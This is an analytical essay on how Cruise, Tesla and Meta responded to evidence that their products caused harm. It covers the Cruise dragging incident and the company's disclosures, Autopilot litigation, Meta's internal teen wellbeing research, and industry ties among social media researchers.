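The car moved again because its software had wrongly registered a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after a side impact, but to stay put after a serious frontal one. This car was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stopped, but a map error prevented the software from recognising this. One of its cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The car stopped because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

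### What Cruise's staff knew and what they told people

The first news reports blamed the Cruise car and did not mention the Nissan, partly because the fire department had left it out of a statement. Cruise's staff knew within minutes that this was wrong, because the car had sent them a 14-second video showing the Nissan hitting the woman. Shortly before midnight, the head of government affairs complained to a colleague that they were afraid to release "an exonerating video" and would get "walloped by media and enemies". The colleague replied that they were "under siege". Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any of Cruise's leaders knew at that point that the car had dragged the woman.

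Other people had seen signs of the dragging. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had travelled after the impact. According to a Cruise employee's notes from the following week, one remote operator in Arizona had seen the woman "flung onto hood" and heard bumps, and another had seen the car already pulling over. Koopman infers that the remote team knew about the dragging almost immediately. The notes don't quite establish that, and Quinn Emanuel could not check them. Its lawyers learned of the two operators only after Cruise's mass layoffs in December, and then one declined an interview and the other did not reply. The crisis team could have asked the operators that night, but there is no sign that anyone did.

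At 3:45 a.m., Cruise's director of systems integrity worked out from the remote centre's data that the car had probably driven on with the woman underneath. He posted this in a chat channel with 77 colleagues, and staff discussed it at a 6 a.m. meeting of more than 100 people. During that meeting, the chief operating officer told other senior leaders that the car had moved one or two car lengths after the collision. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, responded by suggesting a simulation of what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place, which he thought "might be quite powerful".

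Vogt's reply is revealing because he wrote it privately. He had just received bad news about his own car, and his first recorded thought was of a comparison that would make the car look good. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning predicts this kind of selective search for helpful facts. Vogt could turn his attention elsewhere without disbelieving the news. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders were "fixated" on correcting the story that their car had caused the accident.

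The leaders met again at 6:45 a.m. and decided not to change the company's public statement. One person told Quinn Emanuel that the leaders thought editing it would cost them credibility. Cruise's communications staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They had drafted that sentence before they knew about the dragging, but by now senior members of the team knew it was false.

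Cruise planned to show officials a 45-second video of the whole event and wait for questions. Before a briefing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, a Cruise lawyer described the car's second movement as the "Biggest issue candidly". The team prepared an answer in case anyone asked about it, along with a talking point that read "We have not identified a fault in AV [autonomous vehicle] response".

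The video then kept freezing or going blank because the engineer playing it had a poor internet connection at home. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging to NHTSA, to the mayor's office or to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had licensed the cars to drive without anyone inside. The video played properly only at the last meeting of the day, with San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials, who noticed that the car had moved again and asked about it. A Cruise employee seeing the video for the first time compared the moment to a "jolt of lightning".

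The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not disclosed the second movement. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled the software in 950 cars. Vogt left the company, as did 11 employees directly or indirectly involved in the briefings.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" mentality towards regulators. Its lawyers concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead officials. The best argument for this is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that same afternoon, which would have been odd if it was hiding the video from the DMV. But two people recalled hearing that a colleague had come out of the DMV meeting relieved that nobody had noticed the dragging, and one of them remembered the phrase "we dodged a bullet". That relief suggests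 that someone realised the officials had missed something important and did not tell them, though it does not prove that anyone had planned to conceal it.

The case for innocence is much weaker for what Cruise told reporters. Smith, a legal scholar, argues in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Cruise misled the public and that at some point this became intentional. He thinks Quinn Emanuel provided compelling evidence of this but held back in its criticism. He seems to be right. The head of communications argued that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press", but the company had already told the press something false. Self-deception isn't needed to explain why people keep repeating a statement they know is false.

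### How the standard of comparison changed

Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident would not have happened if the Nissan had not hit the woman first. The police also considered the Nissan's driver most at fault. Both judgments are reasonable, but the same reasoning applies to Cruise, because the woman would not have been under a moving car if the robotaxi had stayed where it first stopped. Koopman argues that blaming the Nissan's driver may be fair but does not help anyone find out what was wrong with the robotaxi. Robotaxis will keep encountering bad drivers, and their makers can fix only the robotaxis.

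Koopman's most useful criticism is that Exponent judged the car by a standard that changed from one stage of the collision to the next. Robotaxi companies commonly argue that their cars will be safer than human drivers because sensors detect more and computers react faster, and Cruise's own stated mission was to make its cars "better than human".

The car more than doubled its speed while the woman was walking across its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. Only a very capable machine could justify relying on such a prediction, and California law requires drivers to slow down when they approach someone in a crosswalk. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the software's predicted paths for them became consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for that possibility. Koopman says the account here treats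 the car as a naive robot that nobody could expect to detect the danger. In assessing the car's failure to brake in time, Exponent compared it with a reasonable human driver, who would probably have hit her too.

Whether the software had enough time to react depends on whether it is compared with a human driver or with what a computer can do. The Nissan hit the woman in view of the Cruise car's cameras, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The last chance to brake came 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, so the software had about 2.1 seconds to react. Exponent estimated that people take between two and three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, so nearly all human drivers would have been too late. For a computer, 2.1 seconds is a long time if its designers have taught it to treat a collision in the next lane as a danger.

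If the car's response is timed only from when the woman landed in front of it, the software would have had to order braking at that instant, with no time to work out what had fallen into the road. Koopman is correct that the car could physically have stopped, but no system could realistically be expected to react that fast. His case is stronger if it rests on the earlier warning.

Exponent's engineers wrote that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting the woman. This is hard to reconcile with their own calculation of the last chance to brake, though they may have explained it in the parts that Cruise blacked out before publication. When Cruise announced the findings, it dropped the uncertainty and wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". The same announcement accepted all of Quinn Emanuel's conclusions and expressed remorse, so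 Cruise described the collision more favourably than its own consultants had even while apologising.

Exponent sometimes applied the stricter standard. Its engineers listed the software's failure to anticipate the woman's movement into the car's lane as a contributing factor. They also wrote that an alert human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Comparing a robotaxi with a human is fair if the comparison covers the whole event. A typical human would probably have hit the woman but would not have dragged her. The Cruise car therefore did about as well as a person in the initial collision and far worse afterwards, and it did badly in both parts compared with what a computer with good sensors could have done.

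Some Cruise staff seem to have sincerely believed that the critics were asking too much. In internal discussions that Koopman quotes, they called the idea of tracking the pedestrian through such an accident "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Engineers can't prepare individually for every accident as strange as this one, but they didn't need to predict it to prevent the dragging. The software needed only a rule that a car should not move after hitting something it cannot identify, at least until a remote operator has looked. Cruise had a reason not to have such a rule, because stranded robotaxis had blocked streets and drawn heavy criticism. Koopman suggests that this pressure may have influenced the design.

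### Tesla and the inattentive driver

Tesla has better grounds than Cruise for blaming a human, because Autopilot's users are supposed to watch the road. The death of Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 shows the strength and the limits of this explanation. According to Insurance Journal (2026), George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending down to look for his phone. The car hit a parked vehicle, killed Benavides and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control.

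Tesla's lawyers accused the plaintiffs of "blaming the car when the driver – from day one – admitted and accepted responsibility", according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million in Autopilot crash*. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the fault on Tesla and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it.

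Tesla appealed, and several groups filed briefs supporting it in July 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Business groups argued that the law should not require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August. The court could reduce the punitive damages without finding that Autopilot was well designed, so its ruling may reveal little about the engineering.

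The jury held the driver mostly, but not entirely, to blame. Federal investigators at the NTSB had taken a similar view for years. In 2017, after an earlier death in Florida, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers limit systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to check that drivers were paying attention. The other five replied, but Tesla had not formally done so by early 2020, when the NTSB reported on a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California. Autopilot had steered a car into a highway barrier while the driver was probably playing a game on his phone. The investigators blamed the driver's distraction, but also Autopilot's steering and Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers.

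NHTSA reached a similar conclusion in 2024, when it closed a long investigation of Autopilot. It found that the system took over much of the driving but did too little to keep drivers engaged. By then Tesla had recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings. The federal investigators accepted that the drivers had been inattentive but, unlike Tesla, thought a carmaker should expect inattention and design for it. They had the better argument, because psychologists had known for decades that people are poor at supervising a machine that nearly always works.

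Blaming the driver is sometimes correct. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Texas crash in which a Tesla hit a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. A critic who assumed that Autopilot was responsible because the car was a Tesla would have made the opposite mistake to Tesla's.

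Tesla's marketing had also given drivers a reason to relax. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a pre-trial ruling in the Benavides case that discussed a 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". It later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage. The ruling also mentioned a claim that it would soon be safer for humans not to intervene. This is a version of the changing standard that Koopman found in the Cruise case, since Tesla treated the driver as a legal formality when selling the car and as the safety system after a crash.

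In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. They take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had only limited control over what it did, and their disgrace protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. This can happen even when companies do not intend it, because the person nearest the controls is the easiest to see.

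McGee is only a partial example, since he chose to reach for his phone and was pressing the accelerator. The driver in Mountain View fits better, because Autopilot itself steered towards the barrier. The Boeing pilots fit better still, because the company had not told them about the software they were trying to counteract. The driver of the Nissan in San Francisco does not fit, because he was not part of Cruise's system and deserved the blame for hitting someone and driving away. Cruise used his guilt to draw attention away from its own car, a tactic that can work as well with a guilty person as with a scapegoat.

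### The defence from fleet statistics

The day after the collision, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve how the cars detected people underneath them or outside the area closest to them. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it because of the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the collision an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event.

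He was relying on robotaxi companies' best argument. Human drivers kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States. If robotaxis injure fewer people per mile, then taking them off the road after one horrible accident could cause more injuries, because people would travel in ordinary cars instead. A person can make this argument without trying to protect anyone's reputation.

Cruise described the 2023 collision as its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles of driving. One injury is too few to estimate a rate precisely, and the record was compatible with anything from one such injury every 900,000 miles to one every 200 million (a 95% confidence interval for a count of one). Counting only pedestrians also made Cruise's record look better, because it left out a passenger who was hurt in August when one of the company's cars collided with a fire truck. NHTSA soon opened an investigation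 of four incidents involving Cruise cars and pedestrians, two of which had appeared only on social media.

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has much stronger figures. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Waymo, compared crashes over 56.7 million miles of its driverless trips with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries. It is difficult to attribute gaps that large to a company's bias in studying itself. The fleet has since driven well over 100 million miles.

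Critics have raised three main objections to such comparisons. The first is that people don't report all their minor crashes to the police, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing. This matters less for serious injuries, which are harder to overlook. The second is that the comparisons are fair only if the roads are similar. Waymo's researchers tried to allow for this, whereas Tesla has often compared Autopilot, which people use mostly on highways, with all driving. The third is that deaths are too rare to measure in a small fleet. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

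Even perfect statistics would not show whether a particular accident revealed a fault that should be fixed. Suppose that human drivers would injure 100 people over a certain distance and that a fleet of robotaxis injures 20, five of them because the cars drive off after a collision with someone underneath. Preventing 80 injuries is an excellent reason not to ban the fleet, but the fault should still be fixed, because that would prevent five more. Waymo accepted this in December 2025, when it recalled its software because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses, even though its overall record was still good.

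The statistics are more relevant to whether a company should stop its cars while it looks for a fix. If the cars are much safer than human drivers, a long pause could lead to more deaths. But five million miles of driving was too little for Cruise to know whether they were. Cruise could also have kept the fleet on the road, at some expense, by putting safety drivers back in the cars while engineers fixed the software. Koopman points out that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging and perhaps even the first impact.

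### Which explanations survive the four checks

Cruise's treatment of two similar errors is the clearest sign of an unequal standard. When news reports left out the Nissan's part in the accident, Cruise's staff worked through the night to correct them. But Cruise's own statement to reporters left out the robotaxi's second movement, and the company did not withdraw it until 13 October, when a lawyer wrote, "I don't think we can say this." Vogt's decision about the fleet also relied on an unequal standard. He and his colleague thought there was too little data to justify grounding the cars, but apparently did not worry that there was too little to show the cars were safe.

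Commercial interest alone could explain both decisions as easily as loyalty could. Cruise wanted to expand in San Francisco, and its leaders were due to discuss this with the director of the DMV that day. The language of sieges and enemies suggests that they also took the criticism personally.

The evidence that people knew the contrary facts is stronger for some than for others. More than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging before the first briefing on 3 October. Yet the chief legal officer said that he still did not know about it when he left the DMV meeting, and a vice-president said that she first noticed the second movement while showing the video to the mayor's adviser. If they were telling the truth, they were badly informed rather than biased. A paralegal was responsible for a written report to NHTSA that omitted the dragging, and he said that nobody had told him about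 it. But Koopman points out that a deputy general counsel and the communications director had approved the draft, and at least the deputy general counsel had discussed the dragging that morning. Tesla had received the NTSB's recommendation well over a year before Benavides died, so its managers must have known that investigators considered inattention a design problem, even if they disagreed.

Cruise's staff were suspicious of outsiders. When NHTSA announced its investigation, one employee attributed it to pressure from "the safety advocates/trial bar", and the team prepared to tell the agency that they questioned its motives. When GM urged Cruise to mention the dragging in its next written report, Cruise did so. The difference may reflect the intergroup sensitivity effect, but GM owned about 79% of the company and could insist. Two other decisions do not fit the effect well. Cruise's leaders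 overruled the safety staff who had asked about grounding the fleet, and they showed the complete video to a city transport official whom one of them considered "only capable of looking for fault on us".

Few investigators in the Cruise case were disinterested. Smith notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants, and that Quinn Emanuel revealed almost nothing about GM's discussions. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. That is a reason to be wary of Quinn Emanuel's finding that nobody meant to deceive the regulators, but also to trust the damaging findings, since a law firm is unlikely to invent an "us versus them" mentality for its own client. The NTSB is a better source on Tesla because it neither sells nor regulates cars, and it has found against both the company and its drivers.

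The evidence about motives is better for Cruise than for Tesla. Private messages from the first night show that people at Cruise sincerely believed the story was unfair to them and looked mainly for facts that would correct it. This fits identity-protective reasoning fairly well, but it does not excuse the company for continuing to give reporters a false statement the next day. Tesla's explanations come mostly from its lawyers and advertising, which are poor guides to what its engineers believe. The engineers may be protecting their work, or they may honestly think that a driver who has promised to watch the road should do so.

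## Social media: Meta's own research and scientists tied to the platforms

People disagree about whether social media causes the harm it is blamed for, whereas nobody disputed that the two aircraft had crashed or that the robotaxi had hit someone. Plenty of teenagers who use Instagram are depressed, but so are plenty who don't, and no investigator can establish from one girl's case whether Instagram made her unhappy. A company that doubts it has hurt her may be protecting itself, or it may be reading unclear evidence correctly.

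Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was called Facebook until October 2021, ran its own studies of the question. University scientists ran others, sometimes with Meta's money, data or staff.

### What Instagram's researchers found

*Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) described internal slides that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had leaked to the Wall Street Journal. One slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." According to another, teenagers blamed Instagram, unprompted, for rising anxiety and depression.

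Much of this came from two studies that the company's researchers presented in late 2019. For one, they held focus groups with 40 British and American teenagers, chosen because they were already struggling with low mood, poor body image or similar problems, and surveyed 1,296 teenage users in the United States and 1,309 in Britain. The other was a survey of users aged 13 and over in six countries, with 22,410 respondents according to Digital Wellbeing's *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms*. Respondents reported whether they had experienced various difficulties in the past 30 days. Those who reported any then answered follow-up questions about one of them, including whether Instagram had made it better or worse.

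The one-in-three figure comes from the six-country survey and applies only to girls who had reported a problem with body image. After the leak, Facebook released the slides with its own comments as *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, which reports that fewer than 150 teenage girls answered this question. The table gives their answers alongside those of girls who reported other problems.

| Problem in the past month | Instagram made it better | No impact | Instagram made it worse |
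|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | About 32% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |

The 150 girls were not a random sample. If they had been, their answers would be enough for a rough estimate, with the true share who felt worse about their bodies probably between 25% and 40%. But 150 answers would still be too few to establish that Instagram hurts more of these girls than it helps, because a ten-point gap between "worse" and "better" falls just short of statistical significance.

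The researchers' overall conclusions were fairly measured: most teenagers could cope with comparing themselves to others on Instagram, and the damage fell on a minority. By 2021 they were surveying tens of thousands of people and matching the answers to company records of how long each person spent on Instagram and what they saw there. Two researchers told the Journal that some of their samples were small and that they could not always tell what was causing what.

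### The company's answer to the leak

Twelve days after the story, Facebook's head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), objected in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that the studies "did not measure causal relationships between Instagram and real-world issues" and that some relied on only 40 teenagers.

Some of the company's corrections were sound. The Journal had reported that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced them to Instagram. Facebook's comments on the slides explained that these percentages left out every teenager who had no problems and everyone whose problems had not started on Instagram. Only 16 of the roughly 2,600 teenagers surveyed had suicidal thoughts that they felt had started on Instagram. Raychoudhury described this as about 1% of the teenagers who took the survey, but that is too broad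 a group, since most of them presumably had no suicidal thoughts. Neither she nor the Journal gave the share of teenagers with suicidal thoughts who blamed Instagram, which would have been the most useful figure.

Raychoudhury was much less careful with good news. Although she had said the research could not establish causes, she wrote that one slide "shows that Instagram helps many teens who are struggling". She complained about the sample of 40, then cited the same 40 teenagers' view that Instagram's overall effect on them was positive. She also reported that 38% of girls with suicidal thoughts or a history of self-harm said Instagram had made things better. She did not mention that, by the company's account, fewer than 200 people answered the follow-up questions on suicide and self-injury, a number that apparently includes adults.

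She also grouped the neutral answers with the favourable ones, pointing out that most girls with body image problems said Instagram had made things better or had no impact. About 68% said this, but about 78% said it had made things worse or had no impact, so a critic could have used the same trick to more effect.

Meta's comments on the slides have the same slant. On a slide about teenagers, the company called the causal language in the title "myopic" because the survey measured only perceptions. It then complained that the title left out the favourable answers, such as those on loneliness, and said these "should not be over-interpreted, but they should not be ignored". That is a reasonable way to treat weak evidence, but the company did not apply it to the unfavourable answers on the same slide.

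Part of this has innocent explanations. The researchers had deliberately emphasised the worst results because they were looking for problems to fix, so anyone correcting the slides for outsiders would mostly be adding good news. The Journal was also selective, reporting that 14% of American boys said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves but not that 50% said it made them feel better. Raychoudhury published her reply days before a colleague appeared before a Senate subcommittee, so it is better evidence of what the company wanted senators to think than of what she believed.

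### The deactivation study that Meta stopped

The complaint that surveys cannot establish causes would be more convincing if Meta had welcomed Project Mercury, an experiment it had already started that could establish them. Morris reports in *Allegations against Meta* that the project began in 2019 and was to cover polarisation, news habits, wellbeing and daily social life.

In 2020, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure the effect of deactivating Facebook, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The results became public through a lawsuit that American school districts brought against Meta and other companies. A filing in the case alleges that Meta called off further work, published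 nothing, and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings.

Not everyone at Meta accepted this. Carrier Management (2025) reports that a staffer privately insisted the conclusions were valid. Firstpost quotes an employee's message from the filing: "The Nielsen study does show causal impact on social comparison", followed by an unhappy-face emoji. The emoji suggests the writer disliked the result but accepted it, as Kunda's account predicts when the evidence leaves little room for doubt.

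According to HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression*, Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. The plaintiffs' lawyers chose which messages to quote, so their filing is not a neutral record of the discussion.

The flaw was probably real. People know when they have left Facebook for a week, and if they have spent years reading that it is bad for them, they may expect to feel better and report that they do. Suppose the study had an 80% chance of finding an improvement if Facebook makes people unhappy, and a 40% chance if it is harmless but people expect to benefit from a break. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so someone who had put the odds of harm at 1 to 3 (25%) should have raised them moderately, to 2 to 3 (40%).

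Meta even had an honest reason to trust this result less than it would have trusted the opposite one. People's expectation of feeling better could make Facebook look more harmful than it was, but not less. If they had expected an improvement and felt none, that would have been unusually good evidence in Facebook's favor.

But the obvious response to such a flaw is to run a better study. The researchers could have asked people beforehand what they expected, then checked whether only the pessimists improved. If the filing is accurate, Meta instead ended the work, which is harder to defend than its doubts about the result.

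Meta employees and academics together published evidence that people feel slightly better without Facebook, although nearly five years after the experiment. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two large experiments from before the 2020 American election. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only the first week. An improvement of that size would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile.

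*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares the tests of statistical significance used in Meta's published studies of benefits and harms. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. A Meta study of benefits to wellbeing used a looser limit of 10%. Studies of possible harm to the 2020 election, which Meta's staff ran with academics, used a stricter rule that adjusts for the number of outcomes tested. In one of them, leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The probability of an effect that large arising by chance was 1.5% before the adjustment and 7.6% after it, so the researchers did not count it as significant, although it would have met the 10% limit used in the wellbeing study.

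This does not show that anyone chose a threshold to get a particular answer, since different teams ran the studies. When a study tests many outcomes, some will look significant by chance, so the stricter rule is better and it is fair to criticize the lenient test for benefits.

### How good the scientific reasons for doubt were

Many scientists outside Meta also doubt that social media explains much of teenagers' unhappiness. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, told Michigan Public (2021) that decades of large studies on young people and media had found little. "It's mostly null," she said. Her own peer-reviewed study had 2,100 participants, while the research on the slide covered 150 girls and had not been peer reviewed.

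The best-known exchange on the subject began in 2024, when Odgers reviewed *The Anxious Generation*, a bestseller by the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, for the journal *Nature*. Haidt argues that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage mental illness after about 2010. Odgers answered that most of the evidence consists of small, inconsistent correlations. She argued that studies following teenagers over time tend to suggest that unhappy teenagers turn to social media, not that social media makes them unhappy. She worried that blaming phones would distract from causes such as poverty and violence.

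Haidt replied that he was relying on experiments as well as correlations, and that poverty or violence in America could not explain why girls in several other countries became unhappier at about the same time. He also argued, correctly, that a small average can hide serious harm to heavy users. For example, if leaving a platform improves the mood of one user in twenty by 1.2 standard deviations, a very large effect, and does nothing for the rest, the average improvement is 0.06 standard deviations, the same as Allcott and colleagues found for Facebook.

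Haidt also argues that experiments on individuals can fail to detect the benefit of a whole group quitting. A girl who gives up Instagram alone still has friends who use it, and she may miss what they say there. An experiment that takes a few students off the app could therefore find no benefit even if the whole class would be happier without it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that harm that builds up over years may not reverse in a few weeks. Critics think deactivation studies understate the harm, while Meta thought Mercury overstated it. Both could be right, because participants' expectations inflate the estimate and short breaks lower it.

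Facebook's own tests gave it another reason to distrust what teenagers told researchers. Teenagers in focus groups said that the public count of "likes" on their posts made them anxious. Facebook tested hiding the counts from other users in Project Daisy, and Wells and colleagues report that staff "didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures". Either the teenagers were wrong about the cause of their anxiety or the counts mattered too little for the measures to detect. The company still made hidden counts an option in 2021, after executives argued that the press and parents would approve. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a Harvard discussion paper on the leaked documents, also finds that improving the company's reputation was one of the project's aims. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, publicly admitted that the feature did little to improve how people felt.

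Given all this, an honest and well-informed person at Meta could have thought in 2021 that Instagram did little harm to the average teenager. The company has kept roughly that position. After the leak, Instagram's *Using research to improve your experience* called the research "mixed", and a Meta representative later said the same to a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to openparliament.ca. The accumulating evidence has not all supported the same conclusion, so Meta's unchanged position is less suspicious than it would normally be.

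In 2021 Mosseri told reporters that Instagram's effect on teenagers' wellbeing was probably "quite small". Later that year he told the Journal that some of the problems were not widespread but that their impact on people "may be huge". These statements can both be true, since Instagram could have little effect on the average teenager and still harm some teenagers badly. But a parent who heard only the first statement would not have learned what worried Instagram's researchers most.

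### The verdicts of 2026

Social media companies still face thousands of lawsuits over harm to young people, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Few have reached a verdict, and several of those chosen for trial were settled first. A woman known as Kaley was the first young person whose case went to trial. She used social media compulsively from early childhood and later suffered from depression and anxiety. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that in March a Los Angeles jury blamed Meta and Google's YouTube for her condition and made Meta responsible for 70% of the damages. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with her on every question, according to Good Morning America. Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found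 it to blame* (2026).

Also in March, a New Mexico jury found thousands of violations in the state's case accusing Meta of knowingly harming children's mental health and concealing what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports a penalty of $375 million. In August, the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month. Meta disagrees with the verdict.

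Later that month, Meta settled with nearly every state, ending a federal trial in its second week. The settlement was worth $17 billion according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), and up to $18 billion according to Claims Journal. Zuckerberg would probably have testified if the trial had continued. The first school district due to go to trial settled with all the companies. A second Los Angeles trial, over two more teenagers, ended during jury selection when Meta and then Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* covers Snap's settlement.

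A settlement is almost no evidence about the science, since a company may pay to avoid a trial it expects to win. The Los Angeles verdict is better evidence, but the jurors only had to decide whether the companies' negligence probably harmed one heavy user who started very young. They could be right about her even if Odgers is right about the average teenager.

### Who knew, and whom Meta listened to

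The second check is whether people inside the company had contrary knowledge, and they did. Wells and colleagues report that senior executives had reviewed the Instagram research and that a 2020 presentation to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited it. In March 2021 he told Congress that the research he had seen suggested that using social apps to connect with others could benefit mental health. Some research did suggest this. He also said he believed the company had studied the app's effects on children, but he did not say what it had found.

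In August, two senators asked for the internal research. Facebook replied with a six-page letter that included none of it. The company wrote that there was no consensus about how much screen time is too much, and that it kept such studies confidential to encourage frank discussion among staff. This is a reasonable concern, because researchers who expect their slides to appear in a newspaper will write more guardedly. It would have justified saying nothing about the evidence, but it cannot explain or justify why executives cited outside studies that had found little connection between social media and depression without telling the public that their own research was less reassuring.

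In private messages and comments, Facebook's staff disagreed with one another more than the company's public position suggested. Some Instagram researchers said they struggled to get colleagues to see how serious the findings were. "We're standing directly between people and their bonuses," one former researcher said. When researchers suggested showing users less celebrity content about fashion and beauty, an employee objected on the internal message board that celebrities with perfect lives were central to Instagram. He was objecting to the proposed remedy and might still have agreed with the research.

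The researcher who mentioned bonuses was describing a financial motive. Loyalty to the company or pride in the product may also have mattered, but few of the messages made public express either. The attempt to blame the Mercury result on the "media narrative" is the closest example of identity-protective reasoning in the record, because it attributes an unwelcome finding to the company's critics. But negative publicity can influence what people expect from a week off Facebook, so even this example is ambiguous.

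Meta's treatment of critics does not fit the intergroup sensitivity effect. Haidt was an outsider and a prominent critic, but Zuckerberg contacted him in 2019, and the company invited him to its headquarters in January 2020. Mosseri and his staff briefed him on their efforts to reduce social pressure. Haidt thought these efforts were sincere and described Zuckerberg as "a partisan, but curious". But nobody told him that the company had internal research pointing to a problem. As at Boeing, insiders with bad news seem to have been treated no better than outsiders, which suggests that the content of the criticism mattered more than whether the critic worked at the company.

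The fourth check, what disinterested investigators concluded, is the hardest to apply. Air accident investigators can demand the flight recorder, but nobody had a similar right to Instagram's data. Andrew Przybylski of the Oxford Internet Institute led some of the studies that Facebook's executives liked to cite. He told the Journal that he had received no money from Facebook and complained that scientists could not study Instagram's "active ingredient" without the company's data. Researchers who want the data usually have to work with the company, which may limit their independence.

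### Scientists with ties to the platforms

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, tried to measure how many scientists have such connections. They collected 295 papers on social media, by 1,210 authors, from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They then searched public records for authors' links to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X.

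An author had a tie if she had received funding from one of the four companies, worked for one, or published with one of their employees. The tie had to fall within the journal's disclosure period for competing interests, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*. It did not have to involve the platform the paper studied. A scientist who wrote a paper with a Microsoft researcher and two years later studied Twitter would count, even if neither company had ever paid her.

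| Connection to industry | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A company employee is among the authors | 8% |
| The paper itself reveals some tie | 20% |
| Public records show that an author has a tie | 49% |
| An author or the academic editor has a known tie | 66% |
| An author, editor or reviewer has a tie (estimate) | 80% |

The gap between 20% and 49% is the most striking result. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had at least one author with a tie.

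The 80% figure is less certain because journals rarely name their reviewers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named, and about 30% of them had ties. If each paper has two reviewers and each reviewer has a 30% chance of a tie, the chance that at least one has a tie is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. Authors or editors already had known ties on 194 of the 295 papers. Adding 51% of the other 101 gives about 246 papers, or 83%, close to the 80% from the researchers' statistical model. Reviewers who agree to be named may not be typical. A paper can also count toward the total only because a reviewer once wrote an article with a Google employee, which does not make the paper company propaganda.

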